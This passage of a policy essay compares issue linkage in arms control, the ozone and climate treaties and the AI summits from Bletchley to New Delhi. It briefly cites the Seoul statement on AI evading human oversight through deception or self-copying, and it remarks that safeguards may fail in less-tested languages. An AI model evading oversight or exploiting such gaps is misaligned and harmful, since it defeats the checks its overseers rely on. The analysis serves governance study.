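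States have sometimes avoided a veto by taking a treaty to another forum. The objecting state can then no longer stop others from signing, but the move doesn't give it a reason to join. When India blocked a ban on nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it, and it still isn't in force. In 1997, campaigners and willing governments negotiated a ban on landmines outside the conference, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

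### Compensation and obstruction

A state that refuses one agreement unless it also gets another may be seeking compensation for a loss under the first, or it may be using its consent as leverage to extract concessions. One way to tell is to ask whether the state would gain from the first agreement if it were offered on its own.

| State and issue | What it demanded | Would it have gained from the first issue alone? | Result |
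|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM limits, 1971 | A freeze on some Soviet offensive missiles | No, in Nixon's view | Agreement on both |
| Soviet Union, INF, 1986 | Limits on SDI | Yes, as its leaders soon decided | INF Treaty after it dropped the demand |
| United States, SALT II, 1980 | Better Soviet conduct abroad | Yes, in Carter's view | No ratification |
| Pakistan, ban on producing bomb material, since 2009 | Cuts to existing stocks | No, in its own view | No treaty |

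If a state would lose from the first agreement, removing the second issue gives it a reason to refuse. Nixon would probably not have accepted limits on ABM systems alone, and states without nuclear weapons might have been less willing to sign an NPT that offered them neither technology nor a promise of disarmament. These packages made agreement easier because the other side was able and willing to supply what was missing. Pakistan also wanted compensation, but India would have had to provide most of it and had little reason to.

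When a state would gain from an agreement on one issue alone, demanding a concession on a second issue puts at risk something both sides want. Negotiators still try this because the other government may give in first. But Reagan cared more about SDI than about an INF treaty, and Soviet leaders had reasons for being in Afghanistan that didn't depend on SALT II. Separating the issues works best in these cases because the state that drops its demand still gains from the first agreement.

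A government has every reason to present a demand it added for leverage as one the agreement needs in order to be safe. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev's negotiators could argue that cutting missiles was dangerous while the United States was building a defense against them. That argument was serious for long-range missiles but much weaker for missiles in Europe, and the Americans could not be sure which of the two demands Moscow would hold to until Ligachev and his Politburo colleagues had voted.

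## The ozone and climate record

Supporters of a narrow agenda often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues attributed its success partly to its clearly defined scope. The UN climate talks look like the opposite case. Governments have added one subject after another since 1992, and the world now emits far more greenhouse gas than it did then.

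The contrast between the ozone and climate treaties is weaker than it looks. The ozone treaty covered a narrow subject, but its members also paid poorer countries to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### How the ozone treaty won its members

The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally covered eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Members agreed to halve their use of CFCs within about ten years. They later expanded the list to nearly 100 chemicals and agreed to phase out most of them completely.

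Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. Members also agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. Later they banned imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as air conditioners. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose both a source of supply and part of its export market, so trade with members served as the club good described in the free-riding models.

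China and India still refused to join the Montreal Protocol without money. In London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Members set aside $160 million for the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This was issue linkage in the strict sense, since the extra money depended on their membership. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

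The protocol now has 198 parties, which is every country in the world and the European Union. They have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances on the list, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

The decision rule may have helped too. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. They have usually reached consensus anyway, but a government that holds out knows it could lose a vote. Governments in the climate talks have never agreed on a voting rule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) notes that at the talks in Belém they again applied their draft rules of procedure without the one on voting, which means they must decide by consensus.

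In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty from ozone to climate. It kept the fund, the staggered timetables and the threat of trade restrictions. Industrialised countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, China and most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and India, Pakistan and several Gulf states have until 2028. More than 160 parties have ratified the amendment, and the UN expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, although no climate treaty with emission targets had come close to winning the Senate's consent. American manufacturers already sold replacements for HFCs and wanted the market for them.

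A narrow subject made these incentives easier to design. The fund's staff could work out the cost of converting one refrigerator factory, pay that amount and check that the factory had stopped buying CFCs. Nobody can estimate as confidently the cost of moving a whole economy off coal and oil.

### How the climate agenda grew

The climate talks covered more than emissions from the start. In 1991, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of small island states that rich countries pay into an insurance pool for land lost to rising seas. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 left out the pool, but developing countries secured provisions on adaptation (preparing for the effects of a warmer climate), finance and technology. In return, they joined and accepted general duties to plan and report, though a clause made the extent of their action depend on the help they received.

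Industrialised countries promised only to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had refused a binding target, so this weakness came from the dispute over emissions and not from the other provisions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the closest the climate talks have come to hard limits. It set binding targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012, and none for developing countries. That summer the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. After President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, the other governments rescued it with concessions. They kept developing countries' support by promising them new funds, including one for adaptation. They also gave Japan, Canada and Russia generous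 credits for their forests, which weakened the agreement by making those countries' targets easier to meet.

Some of the added issues came from states that wanted to slow the climate talks. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters demanded compensation for the income they would lose if importers burned less oil, and they held back work on adaptation until other states addressed that demand. *Striving for No*, a 2008 study by the political scientist Joanna Depledge, documents these Saudi tactics. Like Pakistan in the talks on bomb material, the exporters would have lost from an agreement, but no importer was going to compensate them for lost oil sales.

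At the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, governments tried to settle emissions, adaptation, finance and technology together. Near the end, Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, offered to help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 if the major economies, especially China, accepted meaningful emissions cuts and let others check them. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then drafted a short accord among themselves. It included the money, mild checks on countries' cuts and a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, but left each country to set its own emissions pledge later. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected, so the conference only took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

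The crowded agenda made the Copenhagen climate talks harder to manage, but the worst disputes were over who had to cut emissions and who would verify the cuts. A smaller meeting of five governments also failed to agree on binding cuts. Rich countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance in 2022, two years late, and exceeded it in 2023 and 2024, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026).

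The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended the Copenhagen approach to every country. Each government chooses its own target and must update it every five years, but has no legal duty to meet it. On the last day, American lawyers found "shall" where they wanted "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets. "Shall" could have forced President Obama to seek the Senate's consent, so the French hosts changed the word.

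Developing countries accepted targets of their own, and rich countries extended the $100 billion goal to 2025. Rich countries also accepted a separate article on loss and damage, or harm that adaptation can't prevent. In exchange, small island states accepted a statement that the article gave no basis for liability or compensation. They also won a mention of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The Paris Agreement achieved very wide participation, with 195 parties by late 2025, though the United States left for the second time in January 2026. Its depth is harder to judge because governments choose targets they expect to meet. In the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), governments acknowledged that some projections before Paris had put warming above 4°C, and that full implementation of their latest plans would bring it to 2.3–2.5°C. Solar panels and batteries also became much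 cheaper in those years, so the treaty does not explain the whole change.

Developing countries won a loss and damage fund at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022, after three decades of resistance from rich ones. The European Union had offered to support a fund in return for stronger emission cuts, but according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it got the start of a work programme on cutting emissions. About 80 countries wanted a call to phase down all fossil fuels and failed to get one.

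At Dubai a year later, governments set up the fund on the first day and ended the conference with their first joint call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The fund may have created some goodwill, but nobody had made one conditional on the other. By November 2025, governments had pledged $790 million to the fund and paid in $397 million, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025), while developing countries needed hundreds of billions a year.

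The idea of a just transition, which means protecting workers and communities as economies give up fossil fuels, came from American trade unions in the 1980s. Lempriere (2026), in *Q&A*, traces how it entered the climate talks. Unions won a mention in the preamble of the Paris Agreement. In 2018 Poland, a large coal producer that hosted that year's talks, promoted a just transition declaration that 50 countries signed. The Sharm el-Sheikh conference then created a work programme. Rich countries mostly wanted it to deal with workers at home, while some developing countries wanted it to cover support for their own transitions. No government made concessions on emissions to get the programme, and none promised larger cuts in return.

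### What governments traded at Belém

Governments proposed eight additional agenda items before COP30, the UN climate conference held in Belém in November 2025. Brazil, the host, avoided a dispute over the agenda by moving four of them into separate consultations. These covered finance, trade measures, transparency and the gap between national targets and the 1.5°C goal. The result was called the "global mutirão", after a Brazilian word for collective work, and UN News (2025) described it as a single deal that bundled four contentious tracks.

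The next table compares the main demands with what governments adopted. Just transition had its own decision outside the bundle.

| Issue | Who pressed for it | Main demand | What COP30 adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finance from rich countries | India, China, Arab states and others | A three-year programme on rich countries' duty to pay | A two-year programme on climate finance in general, including that duty |
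| Adaptation finance | The least developed countries | $120 billion a year by 2030, triple the earlier goal | A call for "efforts to at least triple" it by 2035, with no baseline |
| Trade measures | China, India and others | A regular agenda item | One dialogue a year from 2026 to 2028 and a high-level event |
| Just transition | The Group of 77 and China | A new mechanism to support countries | A mechanism, with its details and funding left open |
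| The 1.5°C gap | Small island states | A formal response to inadequate targets | Two voluntary initiatives led by the conference hosts |
| Fossil fuels | More than 80 countries | A roadmap for moving away from them | No mention of them |

The trade dispute was mainly about the European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to imports such as steel and cement and depends on the carbon emitted in making them. China called such measures "the new injustice". The adopted wording repeats the 1992 convention's clause against disguised trade restrictions, so critics of the charge gained a place to complain but no new limit on it.

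The European Union openly proposed a trade on the last scheduled day. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the EU was willing to "move beyond their comfort zone" on adaptation finance if the conference delivered on cutting emissions. The Arab Group replied that text targeting any sector of its members' economies was "off the table". In the final text, the date for tripling adaptation finance was five years later than in the previous draft, and the fossil fuel roadmap was still missing. The United Nations points out that the text mentions the subject only by referring to the "UAE Consensus", the decision from Dubai.

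The EU made its offer to the wrong states. Adaptation money might have persuaded some African governments, which had also resisted a direct link to the Dubai decision. But Saudi Arabia wouldn't have received any, and it stood to lose more from a roadmap than anyone was offering. One analyst told Carbon Brief that the text was essentially the most that governments could have agreed without a veto. Brazil promised to write the roadmap itself, outside the formal talks.

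Governments also removed references to trade measures, the move away from fossil fuels and the risks of mining critical minerals from the just transition decision before adopting it. An adviser who followed the talks named China as the main opponent of the passage on minerals, while African states and the least developed countries wanted to keep it. A long agenda can thus split the developing countries that asked for it.

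### The failed pact in Antalya

COP31 met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 and ended two days late without an overall agreement, which had not happened since Copenhagen. Türkiye shared the presidency with Australia, which led the negotiations. The first 29 paragraphs of their 16 November draft covered adaptation plans, the loss and damage fund, historical responsibility and energy security. The draft also included a call for developed countries to reach net zero emissions by 2030, decades before most of them plan to.

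Fossil fuels were again the main dispute. In the European account given by European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters and Russia blocked any wording on fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties then refused a text without such wording. The final draft also gave carbon capture a large role, which some saw as a way to keep burning oil and gas.

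Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely partly on unnamed sources. They say many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance and trade measures, and that groups with more than 100 members did not support the roadmap. The convention has 198 parties, so the two counts can't both be right. Carbon Brief, in *COP31* (2026), gives no such total and reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the text in the final hours.

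Despite the collapse, governments adopted decisions on several subjects that had their own place on the agenda: the finance programme, adaptation, technology and the just transition mechanism. Carbon Brief calls the outcome on just transition fairly limited or procedural. Governments did not settle the $120 billion adaptation target or agree on the forum that examines how climate policies affect other countries, where developing countries had raised trade measures.

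Negotiating emissions separately worked no better than negotiating them as part of the package. Governments could not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for national targets, so both will return to the next conference. Unbundling in Antalya therefore helped governments agree on some of the added issues, but not on emissions, the
problem the convention was written to address.

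About 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035, but it doesn't require that electricity to be clean. Euronews' *Is no deal better than a bad deal?* (2026) reported that some observers saw hope in the collapse, because refusing a weak text at least left the Dubai decision as the most recent collective statement on fossil fuels.

### Why the emission limits stayed weak

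Many developing countries argue that they would never have joined a treaty about emissions alone. They had contributed little to past warming, and cutting emissions seemed likely to slow their growth. China and India refused to join the ozone treaty until it offered money, which supports this argument. So does the clause in the 1992 climate treaty that ties developing countries' action to the help they receive. Developing countries now produce most of the world's emissions, so a climate treaty without them would cover less than half of the total.

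However, the 1992 convention, which nearly every country joined, required almost none of them to emit less. Rich countries were also slow to provide the money they had promised. They agreed to double adaptation finance to $40 billion by 2025 but provided $26 billion in 2023, less than the year before. Governments that made their efforts conditional on that money could reasonably hold back, and those that had no intention of cutting emissions could use the shortfall as an excuse.

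Critics of the wide agenda think it gave large emitters many such excuses. The talks also take time and staff. Negotiators spent more than 80 hours over two years on one review of the loss and damage machinery, and at Belém Kenya delayed its completion because of a grievance over the location of a secretariat's office. Earth Negotiations Bulletin quotes a delegate who said that small countries lacked the people to fill out 200-page applications to the various climate funds. The agenda that developing countries wanted therefore burdens the smallest of them most.

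The criticism explains delay better than it explains weak limits. Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed wording on fossil fuels directly, and under a consensus rule they could have blocked it even if nothing else had been on the agenda. Countries have jointly called for a move away from fossil fuels only once, as part of a very broad package in Dubai. Kyoto had firmer limits, but the United States stayed out and Canada later withdrew.

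The cost of cutting emissions accounts for more of the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of how each treaty would affect the United States.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
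| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

By these figures, the United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if no other country had, mainly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Under Kyoto, it would have paid 27 times what it gained. The estimates are old, and Kyoto's benefits look small partly because its targets covered few countries for only five years. But a tenfold error would not reverse either result.

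Cost can also explain why the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment but would not accept binding climate targets. It can't explain everything, because governments still could not agree on fossil fuels even though solar and wind power became far cheaper in the 2010s. Who bears the cost matters as much as the total. Cheap solar power benefits countries that import fuel and harms those that export it, and each exporter can veto an agreement in the climate talks. Adding issues would have changed the outcome only if they had offered exporters something they wanted more than their oil income.

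### Climate clubs and the objections to them

Some economists and political scientists would avoid the veto by starting with a smaller group. The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a common minimum price on carbon and charge a uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members. In his model, no club of any size lasted without the tariff. A tariff of a few percent could hold a large club together at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but tariffs were much less effective at $100. This limit resembles Barrett's result for large groups.

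Existing climate clubs lack the penalty Nordhaus proposed. The Climate Club that the G7 announced in 2022 shares advice on cleaner industry but imposes no tariffs. At Belém, 24 countries signed a declaration on leaving fossil fuels, but the United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not. Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggests that such coalitions may move faster and push others to follow. They could do so if they make clean technology cheaper for everyone, but a declaration gives an oil exporter no reason to produce less.

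The European Union's border charge comes closer to a penalty, since importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. It has encouraged other governments to consider carbon prices. It also put trade on the agenda in Belém, where Russia warned that ignoring the subject again would "poison other issues". A club that punishes outsiders may therefore add issues to the wider talks it was meant to bypass.

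Critics also object that a club of large emitters would leave out the countries that suffer most from climate change. To address this, the political theorist Robyn Eckersley proposed in 2012 a small council inside the UN process that would include both the most vulnerable states and the largest emitters. This would make the club fairer, but it would not make the large emitters more willing to act. Seventeen major economies, responsible for most of the world's emissions, have met in a separate forum since 2009 without agreeing on binding cuts.

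### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Frontier AI looks more like CFCs than carbon dioxide in the number of actors that matter. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and a few other companies made most of the rest. Similarly, a handful of developers build the most capable AI models, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. An agreement on training limits could therefore start with very few governments, and it wouldn't need to finance a change in how every country produces its energy.

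AI resembles the ozone case less closely on cost. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs and came to support international limits before the Montreal Protocol was signed. AI developers have no safer product they could sell at a similar profit in place of a more capable model. The United States and China also see advanced AI as a source of military power, which CFCs were not. They might therefore see limits on training as more like the Kyoto Protocol than the Montreal Protocol, unless they come to believe that an accident could harm their own populations as directly as ultraviolet light does.

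Verifying an AI agreement is also harder. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was releasing a banned CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China, where the government then cracked down. A secret training run leaves nothing in the air for foreign scientists to measure. But only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so members of an AI agreement could restrict supplies to outsiders, much as the ozone treaty did.

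The case for adding finance and development to the climate talks was that India and Indonesia had to join because their own emissions would grow, and it made sense to pay for cutting them. This reasoning mostly does not apply to AI, because most countries have no frontier training to limit. An AI fund modelled on the Multilateral Fund would have to pay those countries for something else, such as accident reports.

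Some of those countries may still become frontier states. The 1992 convention listed the countries with the heaviest duties by name, and China, which was not on the list, became the largest emitter within 15 years. Governments have argued about the list ever since. The ozone treaty instead used a measured threshold, 0.3 kilograms per person, to determine which countries got a grace period. An AI agreement could base its duties on how much computing power a country's developers use, so that a new frontier state would take on heavier duties without a new negotiation.

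## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The four AI summits are the most direct evidence on agenda widening, because they dealt with the same technology and many of the same governments attended. But there were only four, and each time the agenda changed, so did the host, the invitation list, the wording or a major government. Comparing the summits can rule out some explanations for who signed, but it can't measure how much the added issues mattered.

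### What governments signed

The next table compares the main text that governments endorsed at each summit. For the AI Seoul Summit, this is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it is the summit's declaration (2026).

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
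|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main themes | Risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, trust, innovation, work, sustainability, governance | Skills, access, trust, energy, science, shared resources, growth |
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 61 | 89 |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
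| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades human oversight | Praise for earlier work on safety, but no such risk named | Not mentioned |
| Promises with a date | Meet again in 2024 | Develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |

Even the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK Government, went beyond catastrophic risk to mention food security, biodiversity, bias, privacy and the technology gap between rich and poor countries. But its programme of work covered only the risks of frontier AI. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and develop national policies in response.

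Reports give different numbers of signatories for Paris and New Delhi, partly because governments kept signing after the summits closed. For Paris, the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* gave an early count of 57 countries, plus the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later counted 61 countries and the same two unions, 63 in total. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64, including the Vatican, which probably explains the difference.

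Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for 'safe, reliable and robust AI'* counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsing the New Delhi declaration when it came out on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which brought the total to 89 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) also counted 89 countries and the EU. A figure of 90 countries includes the EU as a country.

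The wider agenda attracted fewer additional countries than the rise from 28 to 89 suggests. Britain invited few governments to Bletchley, and every country that attended is listed on its declaration, so the number could not have been much higher whatever the text covered. The New Delhi signatories also include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Governments so hostile to each other could all sign because the declaration required no concessions.

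According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only summit texts that both countries have signed, and the only dated promise in either was to meet again. Neither the narrow agenda at Bletchley nor the broadest one, at New Delhi, committed the two countries to anything that would have changed what their companies do.

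### The wider and more specific text from Seoul

The Seoul statement suggests that a wider agenda does not always dilute safety. It gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections next to safety, and it covered retraining workers, low-power chips, small businesses and the needs of developing countries. Yet its section on safety is more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

The ministers in Seoul described two kinds of severe risk. An AI system might help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage these risks and in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the level at which a risk would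 count as severe if developers did nothing to reduce it.

The most likely reason for the precision is continuity. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit only six months after hosting Bletchley, and safety had its own section, so officials could develop it without merging it with the other subjects. This supports keeping the parts of a broad agenda separate, though one summit is weak evidence.

The more specific text also lost China's support. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussions, but China is not among the signatories. It may have objected to the wording on severe risks, or to the process, since the text gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes, which at the time existed mainly in the United States and allied countries. Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did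 not sign this text, while Mexico signed for the first time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China later signed the Paris statement.

The texts on testing and safety research had still fewer supporters. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU backed a statement on testing models together with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists these backers, which do not include China. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders' declaration and an accompanying statement on the science of AI safety, both adopted on the first day, again came from ten countries and the EU. This fits the models in which deeper commitments attract fewer members. But the ten were close partners who had invited one another, so the short lists don't show that anyone else refused.

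### Which promises governments and companies kept

The summits also produced promises outside the main texts, several of them from companies or international bodies.

| Promise | Who made it | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international scientific report on AI safety | Governments, from Bletchley onwards | Before the Paris summit | Full report in January 2025, another in February 2026 |
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds | Governments in Seoul | Before the Paris summit | None in the Paris or New Delhi texts |
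| Safety frameworks | 20 companies, from Seoul onwards | Before the Paris summit | 12 of the 20 by November 2025 |
| An observatory on AI and energy | International Energy Agency, in Paris | 10 April 2025 | Launched |
| Data on how people use AI | Companies in New Delhi | The next summit | Due in June 2027 |
| Better tests in more languages | Companies in New Delhi | No date | Nothing to check it against |

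The scientific report is the most durable product of Bletchley. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had commissioned it from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and had also set up the first AI Safety Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out just before the New Delhi summit, so the report continued through two wider agendas, even though the New Delhi declaration does not mention it and the United States no longer backed it.

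No later summit adopted anything that fulfilled the promise on thresholds. In Seoul, ministers had stated only an "ambition of developing proposals", without saying who would write them or what would happen if they missed the date. The crowded Paris agenda may have left too little time for the subject. But President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration would probably have opposed shared thresholds even if the summit had discussed nothing else.

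The companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and others joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework setting the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that the details were due before the Paris summit. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

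By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update that month, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit can have prompted at most nine of the twelve, and some of those nine companies might have published one anyway.

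The frameworks are weak by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores.

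Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. This definition was central to the Seoul commitments, because a promise to stop at an intolerable risk means little unless "intolerable" is defined. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, and most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, so the companies' behaviour could be better or worse.

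The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments were much less demanding. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reported that Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen joined foreign frontier companies in two voluntary pledges. The companies would publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity. They would also improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* says the data is due by the next summit and companies are expected to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing G7 scheme.

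Neither pledge would require a company to hold back a model. The pledge on usage data probably changes little for the largest developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind before the summit. The pledge on languages could matter more for safety than it seems. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less, so better tests in Hindi or Swahili could also expose weak safeguards.

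The energy observatory is an exception among the added issues. It had an exact date and a responsible body, the International Energy Agency, which could launch it without anyone else's consent. The thresholds also had a date, but no single body could deliver them. Most of the promises in the table that succeeded were ones that a single body had the staff and the wish to carry out, whether or not they concerned safety.

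### The refusals in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) called this a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The United States did not officially explain why it refused to sign. Reports quoted in The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) suggested that it objected to the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI".

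Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. It agreed with much of the statement but thought the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided the harder questions about national security. Minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated these objections in a letter five months later and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons".

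Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute questioned the British explanation, telling the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Ministers denied following Washington. "We make decisions based on what's best for the British people," Alex Norris said (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'*).

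Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. Since the two agendas were about equally broad, breadth alone can't explain the change. The other possible explanations are the change of American government, the wording and the host.

The United States signed in Seoul but not in Paris because its government had changed. The Biden administration had endorsed statements full of references to inclusion and sustainable development at both Bletchley and Seoul, but under President Trump the same vocabulary became an obstacle. Something else must explain why the United States signed in New Delhi in 2026, since Trump was president during both that summit and the one in Paris.

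The wording changed a great deal. The next table counts how often some words appear in the Bletchley and New Delhi texts.

| | Bletchley | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 0 |
| "Inclusive" | 6 | 0 |
| "Sustainable" | 3 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 10 |

The title of the Paris statement included the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", so no government could sign it without endorsing them. The New Delhi text kept both subjects but described them as access to AI and energy efficiency. It also included a promise to respect national sovereignty and did not use the word "governance".

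This makes the American position more consistent than it looks. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the American delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He dismissed "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" as excuses for bureaucracy and central control. The New Delhi text did not require him to accept any of these. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* still found the American signature noteworthy, because the Trump administration had withdrawn from several international bodies.

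The host may have mattered as much as the wording. During the summit week India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips, which Nolan described as a significant warming of relations after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed a government that the United States was courting. France offered nothing comparable in 2025, and Vance used his visit to attack European regulation. Nobody can tell from these two summits which mattered more, because India both changed the wording and was a more valued partner.

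Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement don't easily explain why the same government signed the New Delhi text, which is even less clear on global governance and has nothing on national security. The government may have decided that a weak text was harmless, wanted good relations with India, or felt more comfortable signing once Washington had agreed to. A government that objects to one declaration as too weak may still sign the next weak one.

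The American refusal shows that adding an issue to an AI agreement can lose a signature even when the issue imposes no obligations. A few words on sustainability were a problem for an administration hostile to climate policy. Careful drafting can apparently solve that problem, but the New Delhi text dropped the language on risk along with the language on inclusion. India may have removed it to win over the United States, or may simply have preferred a summit about development.

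### Who wanted the wider agenda, and who opposed it

The organisers saw the wider agenda as correcting an imbalance. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said the company pledges would help build "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that balanced innovation with equity, according to DT Next. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, had made a similar case in Seoul, listing safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance.

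António Guterres, then UN secretary-general, made the moral argument in Paris, saying "We must prevent a world of AI 'haves' and 'have-nots'" in a speech published by the United Nations. He also thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries would deepen political divisions. If he is right, inequality gives poorer governments a reason to distrust any rules proposed by the countries leading in AI, including rules on catastrophic risk.

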